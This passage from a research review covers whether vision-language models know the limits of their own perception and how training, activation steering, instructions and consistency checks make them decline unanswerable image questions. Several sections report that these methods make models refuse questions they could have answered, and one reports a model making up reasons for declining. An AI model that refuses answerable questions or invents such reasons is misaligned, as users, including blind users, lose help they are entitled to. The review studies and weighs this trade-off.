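The training still had some practical value. The average score for handing off tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on a model's own results, and to 0.49 after training on another model's. Training can therefore make forecasts more useful without increasing self-knowledge.

Other training methods might teach models more about their limits. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning was better than the supervised method that Kim and Moon used at teaching text models to recognise questions they can't solve while preserving their ability to solve others. This result concerns single questions, though, and the skill may not extend to whole kinds of task.

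In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open text models to predict their accuracy on individual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On less similar questions, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer, right or wrong. A model that always picked the same wrong option on those questions would therefore predict high accuracy. Applied to images, such predictions would be a poor way to find a blind spot like Qwen2.5-VL-72B's tendency to answer "10:10", because that tendency makes its answers consistent.

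### What appears once a model starts answering

Some information about a model's own weaknesses emerges when it starts answering questions. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its own replies. This answer probability had a higher partial correlation with accuracy than the forecasts did:

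| Signal | 26 open models, average | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per task | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

With five questions per task, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the signal does not come from the questions. The scores for single models are rough because there are only 11 tasks. With that few, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and of the two closed models' figures, only Luna's +0.78 does.

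When Kim and Moon asked the models for their confidence right after each answer, the score was only +0.13. The models' stated confidence thus left out much of the information in their output probabilities.

Answer probability is still a weak signal. Its correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in a model's individual strengths and weaknesses. It is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models in general, which matters more for most decisions. Handing off tasks by answer probability scored 0.11 with five questions per task and 0.22 with all of them, compared with 0.84 for the other models' average.

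Kim and Moon also looked for the missing information before the model answers, by training linear probes on the activations of three models at the point where a forecast would begin. The probes detected nothing specific to the model about which kinds of task it does badly. But they had only about 23 kinds to learn from at a time, so they could easily have missed a weak signal.

Reasoning lowered the models' forecasts of their own accuracy but did not clearly add self-knowledge. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B's average forecast fell from 91% to 85%, close to its actual accuracy of 87%, and it identified the harder of two tasks in 56% of pairs, up from 21%. Its lowest forecast was still for finding small details in large images, where its accuracy was above its own average. Gemma-4-31B identified the harder task in 78% of pairs, up from 64%, but the other models' average did so in 89% of the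 same pairs. Kim and Moon tested only these two models with reasoning on.

### Self-knowledge in text models

The idea of training a second model on the first one's results comes from research on introspection in text models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet written, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on facts about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). If both models had relied only on the training examples, neither should have been better at predicting itself.

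Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by internally simulating how its answer would begin and then reading off the second character. This would explain why models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, because a story is too long to simulate in one step. The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change an answer under pressure. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

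Simulating its own answers would not be enough for a model to make the forecasts that Kim and Moon asked for. Its accuracy at counting depends on whether its answers are right across hundreds of pictures it has not yet seen. A model that simulated its reading of the station clock would get 10:07, and it could not tell from that answer that the clock shows 1:20.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether 20 text models could predict which individual questions they would answer correctly. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and compared the models in pairs. If models can predict their own performance, one that answers yes should do better on that question than one that answers no. On factual questions, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only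 0.037, and it disappeared between models of similar accuracy. The models mostly agreed on which questions looked hard and differed in how readily they answered yes.

The apparent exception in mathematics came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been through reasoning training. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem before saying whether they could. This resembles Kim and Moon's result, in which useful information appeared only once a model started answering. However, a single yes or no is a coarse measure and could miss weak self-knowledge.

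Models' reports about their own conduct are similarly generic. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked text models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its forecasts about itself correlated at only +0.24 with its behaviour. Its forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well (+0.28), and other models' forecasts about themselves predicted it better (+0.35). Frontier models showed the same pattern.

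Some of the evidence is positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning information about their behaviour that outsiders lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two models with 8 billion parameters.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* that such an advantage is easy to miss partly because models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. The activations of small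 text models thus contain some information about their own factual accuracy that another model's activations don't. It is unknown whether the same is true of vision-language models and perception.

### What would count as knowing a limit

A behavioural test of whether a model knows the limits of its perception uses only its predictions and its performance. The model passes if its forecasts identify its own weak tasks better than general task difficulty or other models' forecasts do. The forecasts should also change when its ability changes. Binder and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using further training to change its behaviour without telling it how. On the answers that changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Researchers could run a visual version by training a model to read clocks well, then checking whether it predicts higher accuracy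 on clocks without any feedback on its results.

This criterion suits users, who need correct warnings whatever produces them, and researchers can apply it to closed models. But a model could pass part of the test by repeating something it has read. Anthropic's guide for programmers describes counting as approximate, and a model trained on that page could give an accurate warning by repeating it. If its successor counted well, the same warning would be false.

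An internal criterion therefore depends on where the report comes from. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require a self-report to be accurate and also grounded, which means caused by the process it describes. They trained a text model to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked it how much weight it gave to features such as price and noise. At an early stage, the model already chose well, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although the training never included such reports. In versions with accurate reports, choosing and reporting also depended on more of the same internal components.

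*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must also represent its own internal states as states, not just react to them. The paper gives the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable and causally connected to what it reports without monitoring anything as such.

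The internal criterion may require something that doesn't exist for visual weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of behaviour across many situations is not represented in any single pass through a model. Accuracy at reading clocks is such a rate, and it also depends on the times the clocks actually show. Colour-blind people usually learn of their condition from tests and other people's reactions, and we would still say they know about it. The behavioural criterion therefore seems better for deciding which tasks to trust a model with, and the models that Kim and Moon tested mostly fail it. The internal criterion matters more when nobody can check the forecasts, because a report that depends on the model's actual processing is more likely to stay accurate after the model is updated.

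Answer probability comes from the process that produces the answers, but it meets neither criterion, because the model has to attempt the task first and a researcher, not the model, collects and averages the probabilities. Kim and Moon tried to address this by training Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy on a task after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. For degraded images, its statements reflected some of the weaknesses specific to it. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well when trained to read the same answers, so the statements did not require information available only to Qwen3.5-9B.

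## What makes models admit what they cannot see?

Training makes models much more likely to admit that an image lacks the evidence for an answer. Steering their activations and instructing them to decline also help, but all three methods make models refuse questions they could have answered. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on images that don't contain the answer, so there is little evidence that they make models admit uncertainty when they misread a sharp photograph.

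### Training with the wrong image

The researchers behind *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained open models on 3,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image. The model had to answer the first and decline the other three. A preliminary stage taught the connector to match questions with their images. The researchers made 15 training runs with ten models. On 1,000 new questions, training lowered their mirage rates on unsuitable images from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. These are the averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

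| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage, wrong image of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The rate of needless refusals varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. Qwen refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of the right images, and one run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3%. The runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the token that opens a refusal less probable. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

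Whether this is a good trade depends on how often unsuitable images occur. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests include an unsuitable image, in the same mix as in the test. In the average Qwen run, mirages would fall from 4.5 to 0.9, but needless refusals would rise from 26 to 147. That is about 34 extra refusals for each mirage avoided, which might be acceptable for medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

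The researchers also compared training with methods that leave the model unchanged, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a separate set of 500 questions.

| Method | Mirages, unsuitable images | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Judge the image first, then answer | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate program that blocks mismatched images | 6.0% | 25.8% |
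| Probe on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Training (one run) | 6.0% | 29.2% |

The blocking program matched the trained model on both measures, but the trained model answered correctly more often when shown the right images (45.4% against 38.4%). The untrained model got 55.2% right, so training lowered accuracy by about 10 points, although refusals rose by 28 points. Random refusals would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so the model may have refused more often where it would have been wrong. But training also included ordinary questions with answers, and better answers to those could explain the difference.

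The training carried over to MMStar, a test built in a different way, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%. Learning to reject unsuitable images apparently did not make the model better at reading suitable ones.

### Deciding before answering

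He and Chen found that a model's activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.90, even when the model answered both. Their training method, Rep2Act, makes the model use this information. Each reply starts with a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable", followed by an explanation and the answer. A small classifier reads the activations and helps choose the token, and the training penalises replies that contradict it.

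Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered or declined appropriately on 56.7% of the 300 test questions, half of which were unanswerable. A model that always answers would score 50%. Training raised the 3B model's score to 86.3% and the 7B version's from 59.3% to 88.7%.

He and Chen conclude that the method does not cause excessive refusal, because accuracy on three standard tests fell by at most 0.64 points. But on their own test, the 3B model's precision and recall are both 86.33%, which implies that its 41 errors split almost evenly between refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones, and that it refused about 20 of the 150 answerable questions, or 14%. Before training, open models refused practically none. The two findings are compatible, since He and Chen deliberately chose questions for their test whose wording gives no clue to whether they can be answered.

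The gain was much smaller on tests that the model had not been trained for. Appropriate responses rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, which changes questions or images so that the two no longer match. The model seems to have learned mostly to handle He and Chen's kind of question.

A model that declines to answer can also make up its reason for declining. One older method that He and Chen tested inserts "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and leaves the model to finish the sentence. With this method, the model chose correctly between answering and declining 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had a correct answer or a valid reason for declining, compared with 30.0% for the unmodified model.

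### Training the number instead

A model could also answer and give a lower confidence, which avoids the choice between a full answer and a refusal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained models to do this by adding noise to the object in question and leaving the rest of the picture clear. The less confident the model should be, the more steps of noise they added:

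steps of noise = maximum steps × (1 − target confidence / 100)

The model learned to state 100% confidence for a clean object and 0% for one with maximum noise. Zhao and colleagues report that its stated confidence then matched correctness better on two tests of invented objects, with no loss of accuracy.

However, the target reflects how much noise the researchers added, not how often the model is right. An object with half the maximum noise may still be easy to recognise. A sharp image of a clock has no added noise, so this method would teach the model to state full confidence even if it always misreads the clock. To cover such cases, the targets would have to be based on the model's past accuracy, as they were in the experiments that fine-tuned models on it.

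### Steering without retraining

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations while it read the prompt, but not its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the features related to declining to answer, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. Some asked about absent objects or came with the wrong picture. They compared the features active when the model correctly declined with those active when it correctly answered.

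For new questions, the researchers strengthened the three features most associated with declining and weakened the three most associated with answering. The adjustment was larger when the features for declining were already active, which limits refusals of ordinary questions. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an older open model. Each cell shows the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly, then the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer.

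| Why the question is unanswerable | Unchanged | Steered | Instructed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered question or image (UNK-VQA) | 37.5% / 33.2% | 31.5% / 50.3% | 6.1% / 93.8% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% / 78.1% | 75.1% / 84.6% | 63.0% / 97.1% |
| Options don't fit the question | 78.8% / 65.3% | 77.9% / 77.4% | 73.8% / 87.2% |
| Right option is missing | 81.1% / 32.3% | 80.4% / 40.9% | 75.7% / 56.1% |

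Steering had a milder effect than the instruction. On UNK-VQA, the instruction made the model decline nearly every question, while steering lowered its score on answerable questions by 6 points and raised its score on unanswerable ones by 17.

The last three rows come from MM-UPD, which pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. On Hasanov and colleagues' main measure, the share of pairs with both versions handled correctly, steering beat the instruction only when the question didn't fit the image (57.6% against 52.3%). The instruction did better when the options didn't fit (50.5% against 45.5%) and when the right option was missing (37.7% against 30.2%), although they write that steering beat it on all three.

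Steering also worked on text. With it, Qwen3.5-2B declined 88.2% of unanswerable maths problems, up from 71.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. Steering did not help with questions that require combining facts from several passages. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls whether a model declines to answer. They chose the steering strength and other settings separately for each benchmark, so a developer could not expect the same results on an unfamiliar kind of question without tuning.

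A simpler version that steered the raw activations did almost as well on UNK-VQA (33.1% and 45.2%). The sparse features therefore make it easier to see what the researchers are adjusting, but barely improve the result on that test.

### Checking against an answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a safeguard outside the model, for systems in which one program coordinates several models. The program would submit each question with and without the image and in different words, and treat answers as unreliable if they don't change when the image is removed.

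*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on heart imaging, tested the idea in a system that interprets electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans. The individual models still produced mirages, but Asadi and colleagues report that the checks reduced the rate for the whole system to zero without harming diagnostic accuracy. This is good evidence that the method detects when a scan is missing, but it does not show that the system detects when it has misread a scan it received.

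The comparison measures how much the answer depends on the image, which is different from whether the answer is right:

| Picture | Answer with the picture | Likely answer without it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | "Yellow" (right) | "Yellow" | False alarm |
| Dog with five legs | "Four" (wrong) | "Four" | Catches the error |
| Clock showing 7:45 | "8:45" (wrong) | "10:10", or no answer | Misses the error |

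The clock reading passes because the model used the picture and got the minutes right. Chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would also cause many false alarms.

### Asking several times

Another check samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. The usual measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same and applies this formula to the share p of each group:

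entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If a model reads a clock ten times and answers 7:45 five times and 8:45 five times, the entropy of its answers is 0.69. If it answers 8:45 all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether or not that reading is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 read 3:00 as 12:15 in five out of five trials, so its error would pass an entropy check.

Such errors may be common in strong models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra failed most of the questions it missed on *Humanity's First Exam* in every try. Sampling would flag those questions only if the wrong answers differed.

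Results are modest even for unanswerable questions. In He and Chen's tests, semantic entropy identified whether a question was answerable 68% to 69% of the time on their own questions, but only 52% to 53% on TUBench and UNK-VQA. Hasanov and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better on UNK-VQA than token probabilities from a single answer, which take far less computation.

### Looking again

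Better perception could reduce the problem, because a model that reads a picture correctly has no blind spot to admit. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested people and 25 models on 522 questions about what a photograph or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly.

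Models answered 388 of the tasks both directly and in an agent loop, where they could work in many steps and use tools to inspect the image again. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent loop, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Two OpenAI models gained 4.9 and 7.5 points with OpenAI's Codex. The Claude models also produced more than ten times as much reasoning as in the main test, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gain.

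Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of all four models by cause:

| Cause of failure | Direct answer | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed a decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the picture read as alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |
| All causes | 944 | 759 |

The loop helped models find details that are visible on closer inspection, but it didn't help when they mistook overlap in a flat image for alignment in depth. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming in cannot recover lost depth. That can't be the whole explanation, because people answered 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions correctly from the same pictures and videos. The models probably also fail to use depth cues that the pictures contain.

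An agent loop may improve what a model sees without making it more likely to flag what it still misses. The study recorded whether answers were right, but not whether the 759 that were still wrong expressed doubt. In some runs the model had the right reading at first but later rejected it. A long record of cropping and zooming could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Failed runs were somewhat longer than successful ones, with a median of 81 steps against 67, so length might be a weak warning sign.

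For users, the important number is how many wrong answers arrive without a warning:

unflagged errors = errors × share of errors without doubt

The loop cut errors by about 20%. A model that had flagged none of its errors could cut unflagged errors by the same amount if it made as many errors as before but expressed doubt about one in five of them.

People don't flag most of their errors either. Guo and colleagues asked human participants how sure they were. Participants were wrong more often when they were unsure (14.3% of 63 tasks, compared with 5.9% of the rest), but these tasks accounted for only about 9 of their 36 errors.

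### What users can do

Unlike sighted people, blind people usually can't compare an AI's answer with the picture. According to research summarized in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), blind users have developed many ways of checking AI descriptions but still find errors hard to detect, and they sometimes treat the AI as more authoritative than it is.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) is a diary study in which blind and low-vision people recorded 551 uses of an app based on GPT-4o. The app's first descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22% of follow-up questions involved hallucinations. Participants' trust was high overall. An accurate first description is therefore a poor reason to trust the next answer, although newer models may do better. Participants in a smaller study from 2025, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled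 Applications for Visual Interpretation*, rated their trust at 3.75 out of 5, and one "never fully trusted the app".

Users may also blame themselves for the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that participants often suspected their own aim or lighting when a low-stakes answer was wrong. Asking what exactly is wrong with the photo helps, because an answer like "The label is cut off on the left" gives the user something to fix and then test with a new picture.

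How someone asks a question can matter as much as the photo. When first asked whether a photo shows enough to answer, models often say no even when it does, so a "no" is best taken as a reason to try another photo. Demanding a bare answer can make models too willing to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction to answer directly raised untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

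If the answer matters, it is better to change the picture than to repeat the question. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind users already retake photos from other angles, change the background, use their other senses and compare several apps. In its experiment, users became more sceptical when they saw the differences between several AI descriptions of one image. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence. When five or more models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Two apps may also run on the same model.

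A user can also test whether the photo arrived by placing a familiar object, such as a particular mug, beside the label and asking what is next to the label without mentioning the object. A correct reply shows that the model received the picture, but not that it read the label correctly. One participant in the study of trust said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%." For a dose or an expiry date, the user still needs a source that doesn't depend on the photo, such as a pharmacist.
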